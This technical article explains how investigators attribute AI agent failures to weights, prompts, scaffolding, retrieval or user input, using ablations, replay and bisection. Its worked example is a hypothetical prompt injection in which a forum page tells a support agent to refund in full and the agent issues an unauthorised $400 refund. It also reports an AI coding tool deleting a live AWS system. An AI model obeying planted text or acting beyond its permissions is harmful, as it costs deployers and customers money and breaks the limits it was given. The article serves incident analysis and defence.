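# Attributing AI failures to weights, system prompts, scaffolding, retrieval and user input

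## The layers of an AI system and what it means to attribute a failure to one

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Few people use a model by itself. The companies that deploy one give it standing instructions, connect it to documents and tools, and add software that controls which text reaches it and what happens to its output. If such a system leaks a private file or makes a payment it shouldn't have, the harmful output depended on all of these parts. Failure attribution is the attempt to estimate what each part contributed.

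A layer is one part of a deployed AI system that somebody can change separately from the rest. There are five.

| Layer | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numerical parameters of the model, which training fixes | The company that trained the model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's input | The developer or the business that deploys the system |
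| Scaffolding (many papers call it the harness) | The software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools, keeps its memory and enforces permissions | Whoever built the agent, with some settings left to the deployer |
| Retrieval | The search step that puts documents into the model's context, together with those documents | The deployer runs the search; outsiders often write the documents |
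| User input | What the user types or uploads | The user |

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a longer list of what shapes a model's behaviour, with separate entries for training data, training goal and architecture. Nobody can remove one of these three from a finished model without retraining it, so they count as a single layer for most investigations.

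### One request from start to finish

The order of events matters because each layer enters at a different point. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that order for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's machine.

The scaffolding begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces an output. In Codex, the context is a list of items, each with a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex first adds a description of the file and network permissions, then any developer instructions from a configuration file, further instructions from several other places, a note on the working directory, and finally what the user typed. OpenAI's server puts the pieces in their final order and supplies the system message, whose content the software on the user's machine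 does not control.

The model then generates an output by sampling each token from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different results on different runs. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffolding to run a command. For a tool call, the scaffolding runs the command, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

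Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write one turn of this loop as

$$c_t = \text{Context}_h(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

where the scaffolding $h$ builds the context $c_t$ out of the task goal $g$, the observations so far $o_{\le t}$ and its stored memory $\mu_t$, and the model $M_m$ samples an output $y_t$ from that context. They call $y_t$ a proposal. An action happens only when the scaffolding carries the proposal out, and it can refuse. A model that proposes a refund has not yet paid one.

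The layers are harder to separate than the table suggests. In Codex, the scaffolding writes the note on the working directory, but the note carries the role "user", so a passage's role does not show which layer it came from. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and in an early implementation the model wrote this summary. A sentence in the summary may have originated in a document, been processed by the weights, and entered the context because the scaffolding requested a summary. The harnesses that Zhang and colleagues compare also have their own built-in prompts, so changing the scaffolding changes some of the instructions too.

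Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide causes differently, into system factors (training data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate, and advise analysts to choose whichever category points to a useful fix. The table above has no row for cognitive errors because a cognitive error can't be replaced on its own, since Ezell and colleagues describe such errors as arising from the system and its context.

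Control over the layers is usually split between firms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI controls both the weights and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent. But HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and has its customers fill in prompt templates, so the customer cannot inspect the model and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. This split determines who can run which test. For example, a HubSpot customer can quickly try a different prompt but cannot alter the weights.

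### An unauthorised refund

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer-support agent on a model rented from an AI company. A customer writes that her $400 espresso machine arrived with a cracked tank and asks what she should do. The scaffolding looks up her order and searches the shop's help documents. One of the results is a page copied from a public forum, where somebody has written that support agents must immediately refund damaged goods in full. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool for $400, and the scaffolding executes it. The shop's policy allows a full refund only if the customer has returned the machine or a staff member has approved the refund, and neither had happened.

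The forum text is a prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or tool result that the model follows as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* similarly describes the attack as malicious content in untrusted text that attempts to override the instructions to the AI. OpenAI also specifies that its models should follow instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, each with an authority level, and a stranger on a forum is none of these.

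The system prompt also contains an instruction to settle complaints without escalating them to staff, and the scaffolding requires no approval for refunds of any size. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that act on other systems, and a refund is plainly an action. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the same guide advises builders to have agents hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human. The shop's system prompt and scaffolding both go against this advice.

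The forum page had been in the shop's index since the spring. On a Monday, the shop added the sentence about not escalating, and the refund went out that Thursday.

### Three questions in one

"Which layer caused it?" can mean at least three things, and the refund gets a different answer under each.

Attributing a failure to a layer can mean identifying which layer changed. On the Thursday, only the system prompt had changed. Engineers ask which layer changed when a system that used to work stops working, and this often leads them to the quickest repair. But it misses every weakness that was there all along. The scaffolding had never included an approval step, so the lack of one did not count as a change.

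Attributing a failure to a layer can mean that changing that layer would have prevented the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri et al., 2026) uses this idea to find the faulty step in an agent's run. Drawing on work on actual causation in philosophy and computer science, it counts a step as responsible if replacing that step and rerunning everything after it turns failure into success. The same test works for layers. Deleting the forum page would have prevented the refund, and so would an approval step if the person approving knew the policy. Restoring the previous week's system prompt or using a model that resists injections better might also have prevented it. Rewording the customer's complaint would probably have made no difference. The failure can therefore be correctly attributed to more than one layer, and the system prompt, the only layer that had changed, is a less certain answer than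 the forum page.

Attributing a failure can also mean estimating how large a share each layer contributed. Altering one layer at a time doesn't give usable shares, because they can total more than 100%. If removing the page prevents every such refund, and adding the missing approval step does too, each would account for 100% of the failure, for a total of 200%. One way to get shares that add up is the Shapley value, a layer's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the layers could be added. Calculating it requires failure rates for combinations of layers, not just for each layer altered alone. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes an estimator of this kind for the steps of a run, so far validated only against synthetic cases with known answers.

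A company that blames "a recent prompt change" may therefore be telling the truth about what changed without telling its customers what they wanted to know, which is what would have stopped the refund. Ezell and colleagues make the related point that poor input screening and a malicious web page are both factors in the same prompt injection incident, and that each suggests a remedy for a different party to carry out.

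### The two-arm experiment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based only on reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. By that argument, the record of this incident cannot settle these questions, even though the refund follows the forum page and the wording matches.

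Counting over many transcripts does not solve this problem, as their own attempt shows. They asked which channel delivers the attacks that succeed against agents in ActBench, a collection of safety tests. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks. They could label 266 task pairs, and service responses carried the attack in 225 of those, or 84.6%. The share of successes therefore reflected how the benchmark's builders had distributed the attacks. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with no difference between the channels.

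The alternative is to change one layer and run the system again. The change can be an ablation, which removes all or part of the layer, or a substitution, which replaces the layer with another version. For the refund, the investigator restores all five layers as they stood on the Thursday, connects the refund tool to a dummy account, and defines a failure in advance as a refund that the policy does not allow. The investigator then compares runs of the incident's configuration with runs of one that differs in a single respect. Deleting the whole forum page is the simplest change, but the search step may then retrieve another document in its place, so cutting only the injected sentence is a cleaner test.

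Each arm needs many runs, because the model samples its output. The quantity to compare is the failure rate, the share of repeated runs of one configuration that end in the failure under investigation. Suppose the results are these:

| Arm | Runs | Unauthorised refunds | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on the Thursday | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| Injected sentence removed | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |

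The Wilson interval is a standard range for a proportion, and it gives sensible results even when the count is zero. In that case its upper end is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95%, so 200 clean runs give $3.84/203.84$, or about 1.9%. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 complaints a month could still see almost 190 bad refunds a month. To push the upper end below 0.1%, the investigator would need about 3,840 clean runs. The difference between the arms is nonetheless far too large to be due to chance. In this configuration, the injected sentence raises the failure rate from near zero to about 30%.

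The table also shows why a single rerun provides almost no evidence. Even with the injected sentence in place, 70% of runs end without a refund, so one clean run after removing it was likely anyway. The same problem applies to the scoring rule in *CausalFlow*, which counts a step as responsible if any of $K$ replacements rescues the run. On a system that samples afresh and fails 30% of the time, three replacements that had no effect would still produce at least one rescue in 97% of cases ($1 - 0.3^3$).

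Published experiments are often small. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, with ten runs per condition. The injected product ranked first in all ten runs with injected text, and the attack outcome never occurred in the ten runs without it. Ten runs are enough to show a difference that large, although the true baseline rate could still be as high as 28%. Another attack in the same tests, aimed at customers' credentials, exposed data in two of ten runs, compared with none in the baseline. This attack may have a real effect, but the runs do not establish it, because if it had none, two failures among the twenty runs would both fall in the attack condition about 24% of the time.

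An ablation can show that the first guess about where a fault lies was wrong. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) sought the computations inside models that make agents ask needless questions. The first failure it examined was an agent repeating a question the user had already answered, which happened at rates of 45% to 67% across three models. This looked like a defect of the models, but it disappeared once the scaffolding showed the agent its own previous question. Later, retraining a model to imitate corrected behaviour brought the same failure back, this time through the weights. The failure had come from two different layers, and the behaviour alone did not show which one was responsible. The paper recommends trying the easy scaffolding ablations before examining the model's internals, which seems right.

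### Compared with what?

Every such experiment compares the layer in the incident with some other version of it, the reference version. Writing $F$ for the failure rate, the measured effect of layer $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = F(\text{incident}) - F(\text{incident with layer } i \text{ at its reference version})$$

and it has no value until somebody picks the reference. For the forum page the choice is easy: the same page without the injected sentence. For the system prompt there are already two candidates, last week's prompt and no prompt at all, and they may well give different answers.

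This causes the most trouble when assessing the weights. Suppose the reference is an ideal model that never obeys a stranger's instruction. Its failure rate on the refund task is zero, so all 30 percentage points are attributed to the weights. The same comparison would attribute nearly any incident to the weights, because an ideal model would have seen through the misleading document, noticed that the system prompt conflicted with policy, and asked for approval even where the scaffolding did not require it. The exceptions are harms that arise after the output, such as when scaffolding pays the same refund twice. But the failure could equally be attributed to the scaffolding, since ideal scaffolding would have blocked the payment whatever the model proposed. An ideal reference attributes the failure to whichever layer it is applied to, so it provides almost no information about the incident.

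Deployers also cannot buy a model that resists every injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Every model succumbed to some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, though attackers could see the full conversation, which made their task easier. The seventeenfold difference between models is a good reason to count the weights as a factor in injection failures. But a company that had deployed the best of the 13 would still have been exposed, and a fair comparison has to take that into account.

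The lack of a flawless reference also limits what a null result can show. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, instructions planted in a group chat succeeded against every model tested. The paper infers that the fault lies at least partly in how the agent handles chat content. That may be right, but a weakness common to all the models would produce the same pattern, and the paper warns that there were only four group-chat cases. One could test between the two explanations by holding the weights fixed and changing how the scaffolding presents the chat.

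Public disputes about blame can depend on the same choice. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, Amazon's tool for tracking cloud spending, went down in one region. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by The Decoder, the outage lasted 13 hours and came after an Amazon AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate the system. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), "not AI", because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo acknowledged that a person could have made the error but said that an AI agent had made it in this case.

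Amazon compares the incident with one in which another tool or an engineer has the same excessive permissions. Its critics compare it with a December in which the agent never took the action. Both accounts can be true. Distinguishing them would require the rate at which the AI tool deletes a live system when its permissions allow it, and the rate at which engineers with the same permissions do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement gives neither rate. The safeguards it added afterwards included mandatory peer review for production access, a change to permissions that would apply to both people and AI tools.

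## Recording and replaying the incident

The two-arm test of the refund requires the investigator to restore all five layers as they were on the Thursday. By the time anyone investigates, the shop may have edited the prompt again, the search index has probably added new pages, and the customer's order includes a note that the refund was sent. The accuracy of a rerun therefore depends on what was being recorded when the failure happened.

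### What to keep

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, and the settings sent with each request | The rerun may use other weights, or the same weights with more or less randomness |
| The full context of every model call | The investigator has to guess what the model was responding to |
| Retrieved passages, and the version of the search index | Nobody can tell what the search would have returned in place of a deleted page |
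| Tool definitions, arguments and raw results | Live tools return today's data, and a reworded tool description can change which tool the model picks |
| Scaffolding version, with its built-in prompts, output parser and retry rules | A software update since the incident passes for an effect of the layer under test |
| Files, databases and outside services as they stood before the run | The order already shows a refund, so the agent faces a different case |

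Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a logging system, SymTrace, that packs much of this into one bundle:

$$S = \langle T, s_0, c, G, O, R \rangle$$

Here $T$ is the task, $s_0$ the initial state, $c$ the runtime configuration, $G$ a graph of which events depended on which, $O$ the order in which they happened, and $R$ the recorded model and tool calls with their results.

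Logs can be wrong even when they look complete. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on synthetic compliance and data-repair tasks. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens) as zero, but the requests had omitted the setting, so those runs used the provider's default. The test software also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision changed between runs, the ones most worth investigating, and put empty lists where the tool outputs belonged. When the software could not find a decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default label that looks the same in the logs as a real decision. An investigator could therefore blame the weights for a decision that came from the scaffolding.

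Recording what actually crosses the network avoids the first of these errors. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that works this way and signs the finished record, on the grounds that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. An agent that can write to its own log can also falsify it. The signature protects the record only from later changes and doesn't correct errors already in the log when the recorder signed it.

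Privacy is a reason to record less, because a full record contains customers' messages and sometimes passwords. The replay tool in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) removes secrets before it stores anything. That seems sensible, but if the removed text influenced the model, a rerun from the redacted record doesn't reproduce the conditions of the incident.

### What a thin record costs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much harder it is to attribute a failure when the record is incomplete. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled each run with the component responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then had to identify both by browsing the record, parts of which the researchers withheld.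 "Metadata" here means the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design and code, while "inputs" means the context each component received.

| Record available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 76%" is the relative increase from 17% to 30%, a rise of 13 percentage points. Inputs matter more than metadata for finding the step, because a log of outputs may show that a search returned the forum page but not whether the scaffolding then passed the page to the model.

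An answer counted as correct in this test if it agreed with people who had also only read the record. Their first independent labels for the step agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would probably get more out of the full record, but no model can use inputs that weren't logged. When Chen and colleagues also let the method rerun the system from a suspect step, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than the one from logging the inputs and metadata.

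### Why identical requests give different outputs

Even a perfect record doesn't guarantee that the rerun will repeat the incident. The same context often produces different outputs even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to arithmetic.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, which makes the order of addition matter:

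$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Given exactly the same set of requests, a server returns exactly the same results, because the computation that produces a model's output normally contains no step that depends on which of the graphics chip's parallel cores finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish, and so add their results, in a random order.

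Replaying a request can produce different text because other users' traffic affects the rounding. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic (kernels) split long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes how the results are rounded. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this rounding can determine which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

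The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80 distinct answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, which is software for running models on one's own machines, so a business that rents its model can't install it.

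A small difference can lead an agent to make a different tool call, which can change the rest of the run. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks at temperature 0, and the same failure recurred in only 67.97% of the full reruns. When SymTrace held everything before a chosen step fixed, the figure rose to 80.78%. Arithmetic differences may not explain all of the remaining gap, because the tools after that step were also live. The best method that regenerated the whole run fixed only 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. Most of the reruns that escaped the original failure must therefore have failed in some other way, so there is good reason to define the failure narrowly before counting how often it recurs.

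Setting the temperature to 0 for the rerun changes the configuration under investigation. Suppose the shop's agent ran at a higher temperature and issued the refund in 30% of runs. At temperature 0 it might issue the refund almost never or almost always, depending on which output is most probable. *Causal Agent Replay* also points out that some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. On a hosted model, the investigator should keep the production settings and alternate runs between the arms, so that changes in the provider's systems affect both about equally.

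### When the provider changes the model

Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that providers change weights and routing without notice, so running an agent again is a new experiment, not a reproduction. These changes may leave no visible trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, a number that is supposed to fix the random choices. None of the four comparable calls reproduced its output, while a model on a serving path they controlled reproduced 34 of 34. None of the hosted responses included a system fingerprint, which some providers use to identify the configuration that served the request. Four calls is a very small sample. The provider may also have ignored the seed, and a customer would have no way to find out whether it had.

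If the provider retires the model, the investigator can no longer run the incident arm on it. The recorded outputs still show what the old model did on the Thursday, but nobody can measure how often it would have issued the refund, with or without the injected sentence. Running both arms on the successor fairly tests the sentence's effect on the successor. Comparing the old model's recorded refund with clean runs of the successor is a weaker test, because two layers have changed and the successor might have ignored the forum page anyway. It is therefore best to run both arms soon after the incident, even before anyone has decided which layer to suspect. A deployer that holds its own copy of the weights has more time.

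### Playing back and running live

Some tests can still be run when the model is no longer available because they don't need new output from it. Chronicle can play back a whole run, returning the recorded output for every model and tool call. It can also play back some calls and run the others live with new code. Chawla and Koul tried both on six small incidents. In one, a refund tool paid out an amount derived from the order number, and the repair was a cap on refunds. Full playback could not show whether the cap worked, because it returned the recorded bad refund with or without it. When Chronicle played back only the model's first output and ran the tool live, the faulty code failed the test and the repaired code passed it in all six incidents.

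They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests with a live tool detected 51 of them, including every one that let the recorded unsafe action through. Full playback detected none. But the model calls were simulated, and the same people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests. The results therefore show that the mechanism works, but don't show how many real faults it would catch.

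In the espresso machine case, the investigator can use the recorded output to test changes to layers that act after the model responds, but not changes to layers that act before. An approval step comes after the output, so the investigator can feed the recorded refund request to the new scaffolding and see whether it stops the payment. Finding out what the agent would try after a refusal requires a live model. The forum page comes before the output, and the model requested the refund in response to a context that contained the injected sentence, so the recording can't show what the model would have done without it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that enforces this distinction. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each request to the model and returns a recorded response only if the hash matches. Deleting one sentence from the context changes the hash, so the software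 won't return the recorded response.

### Exact and distributional replay

A replay is exact if the continuation from the restored point matches the original bit for bit. It is distributional if individual runs may differ but each kind of outcome occurs as often as it would in the original system. The kind an investigator needs depends on the claim they want to test.

Distributional replay is enough to show that the injected sentence raises the rate of unauthorised refunds from near zero to 30%. It can't always show that this customer would not have received this refund without the sentence, because that claim is about a single run. The rates settle the question if the refund never happens without the sentence, since it would then not have happened on the Thursday either. But if the rates were 30% with the sentence and 10% without it, 30 of every 100 runs with the sentence would fail, and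 at most 10 of those would have failed anyway. The sentence would therefore have made the difference in 20 to 30 of the 30 failures, and the rates don't show whether the Thursday run was one of them.

That requires exact replay, with the same random draws in both arms. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because the same random number may select a different token once the contexts differ. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves the sharing of random numbers between diverging contexts as an unsolved refinement. For agents on hosted models, investigators can usually make claims only about rates.

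The result of a replay also depends on the point from which it starts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate the state of the environment (files, databases) and of the running process (random number streams, open connections) from the history that the agent sees. An investigator who edits only the history measures the effect of what the agent reads, with the environment and process left as they were. If the agent had already written "refund approved" on the customer's account, deleting the forum sentence from its context would leave that note in place. To measure the sentence's total effect, the investigator has to restart from before the agent read it.

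### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that every replay-based claim come with a replay certificate as evidence that the restored state is the right one. The certificate is a measured rate of agreement between runs continued from the restored state and a separate reference run, and the investigator sets the required rate in advance. For claims about rates, the certificate must instead show that restored and live runs match on a named measure, within a margin also set in advance.

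Their snapshot experiment shows why checking the files is not enough. They took snapshots at 24 points in a benchmark of tool-using tasks where tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script made the decisions in place of a model. They then restored each snapshot five times, in new processes started with the same random seed as the live run.

| Comparison | States that diverged, 5% tool failures | States that diverged, 20% tool failures |
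|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the position of the random stream restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots were byte-identical and the copies matched one another exactly, but the copies often differed from the live run they were supposed to reproduce. A stream of random numbers determined which tool calls failed, and the snapshot did not record the position in that stream. Each copy therefore started the stream from the beginning, while the live run had already used part of it. The copies differed from the live run about as much as runs with unrelated random numbers would have (roughly 11 and 20 of 24). Rebuilding the state by re-executing all the earlier steps removed the divergence.

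A second problem occurred in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Copying the saved database files back had no effect because the program kept using a copy in memory. This raised no error, and the problem was found only by checking the restored state.

The experiment had no model in the loop, so it does not show whether such a slip would change what a real agent does. The slip did not change any final grade, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so a check on outcomes alone would have reported perfect replay. The agreement between copies is more worrying for claims about rates. If the investigator restores the refund incident 200 times with one seed, every run may have the same sequence of tool failures, and the 200 runs would then carry less information than the Wilson interval assumes. Using a different seed for each run avoids this.

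None of the earlier rerun methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay*, reports a measured certificate. The shop could produce a rough one from its logs by taking Thursday's real complaints in which the forum page reached the context and comparing their rate of unauthorised refunds with the 30% in the reruns. The complaints would vary and there might be few of them, but a rate of 2% would be a clear sign that the restored system differed from the one that refunded the espresso machine.

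## Comparing the system before and after it changed

Many investigations begin with a system that worked until recently. Something has probably changed since then, and undoing that change may end the failure. The change can be in any layer. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's sycophancy in spring 2025 by restoring earlier weights, and a prompt change preceded Grok's offensive posts that July.

### Listing the changes

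The investigator starts by listing every change made to any layer before the failure began. *FIXME* (2021), a paper on cloud operations, describes checking a component's recent changes to find out why it raised an alert. For an AI system, the list also has to include changes that nobody deployed and that release notes don't record, such as new pages in a search index or changes in users' habits. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), which reported on OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of complaints about Codex, found no single large cause. One smaller cause was that more sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose.

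A deployer that rents its model can't list every change to the system. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, found by checking 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months. Two of the providers replied that they could not share details. The checks look for shifts in token probabilities, so a suspected change didn't necessarily make the outputs worse.

Next, the investigator checks each change against when the failure began and whom it affected. A change that reached only some users can explain only their failures, and its effect is easy to miss in the overall failure rate. If a change reaches a share $e$ of requests and raises their failure rate by $\Delta$, the overall rate rises by only $e\Delta$. For example, a change that reaches 5% of requests and adds 20 percentage points to their failure rate raises the overall rate by one point. The effect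 is much easier to see if the investigator compares the users the change reached with those it didn't, before and after the date of the change.

### Bisection with noisy tests

If many changes remain, the investigator can bisect them by testing the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, keeping the half that must contain the cause, and repeating. Searching 64 changes this way takes six tests. *BISCEPTER* (2026) reports that in a compiler, an operating system kernel and a database, half of the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes, so starting near the most recent changes is often faster.

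For an AI system, each of those tests is a comparison of two failure rates, and a small difference takes many runs to detect. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend running both versions on the same tasks and looking only at the tasks whose result flips. If a share $p$ of tasks flips, then detecting a drop of $\delta$ in the success rate 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes about

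$$N \approx \frac{p\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. With $p = 10\%$, which is typical of the comparisons in the paper, a three-point drop takes about 690 tasks. If each version had its own set of tasks and succeeded on about half of them, it would take about 3,400 per version. Agents probably need more than 690, because their results vary more from run to run than those of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues studied.

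Errors also accumulate over the search. If three of the six tests should detect the drop and three should not, all six come out right only about 44% of the time ($0.8^3 \times 0.95^3$, assuming independent errors). One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half without warning, so the investigator should retest the change that the search identifies on its own.

Finding no regression in a version rules one out only under the conditions tested. Tibo and his colleagues evaluated every version of Codex's command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no regression. But Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced severe slowdowns to a change first released in version 0.43.0, on 1 October 2025. The change removed settings that some machines need to find their fast mathematical libraries, which made one of his test programs run about 11 times slower. The fault appeared only on certain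 machines and remained for more than two months after OpenAI's investigation ended.

### What a successful rollback proves

The last step is to undo the suspected change and check whether the failure disappears. Suppose the shop removes Monday's sentence about not escalating complaints, and unauthorised refunds fall from 60 to two in 200 reruns. That shows that the sentence made a difference while the forum page was in the index and refunds had no approval step. The sentence might do no harm without the forum page, and the prompt may not be the layer that most needs repair.

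A rollback in production is weaker evidence, because one release may undo several changes and users' requests differ from week to week. If the failure is intermittent, one pass after the rollback proves as little as one clean rerun of the refund. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) raises the same problem for software tests that fail only some of the time. Putting the change back and seeing the failure return would rule out most of these explanations. A company can do this in reruns, but it won't want to do it to real customers.

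The fix that ends an incident may also have little to do with its cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services up to early 2024. It attributed 21.5% of serious incidents to code bugs, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code and 15.2% with rollbacks, which are quicker.

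### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began complaining that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Layer | In effect | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
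| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Scaffolding | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | Scaffolding | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to limit the length of messages | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

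The effort setting, which Claude Code sends with each request, controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits.

The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn of that session. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, which users noticed as forgetfulness and repetition. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the shortened requests no longer matched the text its servers had cached.

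These changes looked like one general decline because they began on different dates and reached different people. A user who set effort to high and worked in short sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while one who left sessions open overnight could have had trouble from 26 March. Anthropic calls such sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) estimated in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

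A simple bisection by date would also have identified the wrong change. Between a good version from 1 March and a bad one from 18 April, the midpoint is 25 March, when the lower effort default was in effect. That version would fail a general test of quality, and the search would then go back to 4 March. But Anthropic had already reversed the effort change on 7 April, so it could not explain a failure on 18 April. Bisection assumes that a failure, once introduced, stays, but here one cause had ended before another began. There were also many other candidates. The version number rose from 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists releases on consecutive days in between.

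Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the caching bug because of two unrelated experiments. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic released both the length limits and the new model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April, so dates could not separate their effects. The limits were an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop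 on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.6 result is more informative because it shows that the instruction lowered performance without the new weights.

Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each contained. If it ran 20 evaluations, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 64%, although a drop on both models makes chance a less likely explanation. A small test suite would almost certainly miss an effect of this size. When a public tracker suggested a decline in January 2026, a co-author of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, objected that the tracker ran only 50 tasks, once a day. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error on one run is about 14 percentage points either way. In the same discussion, Thariq, of the Claude Code team, confirmed that a scaffolding fault had been introduced on 26 January and rolled back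 two days later.

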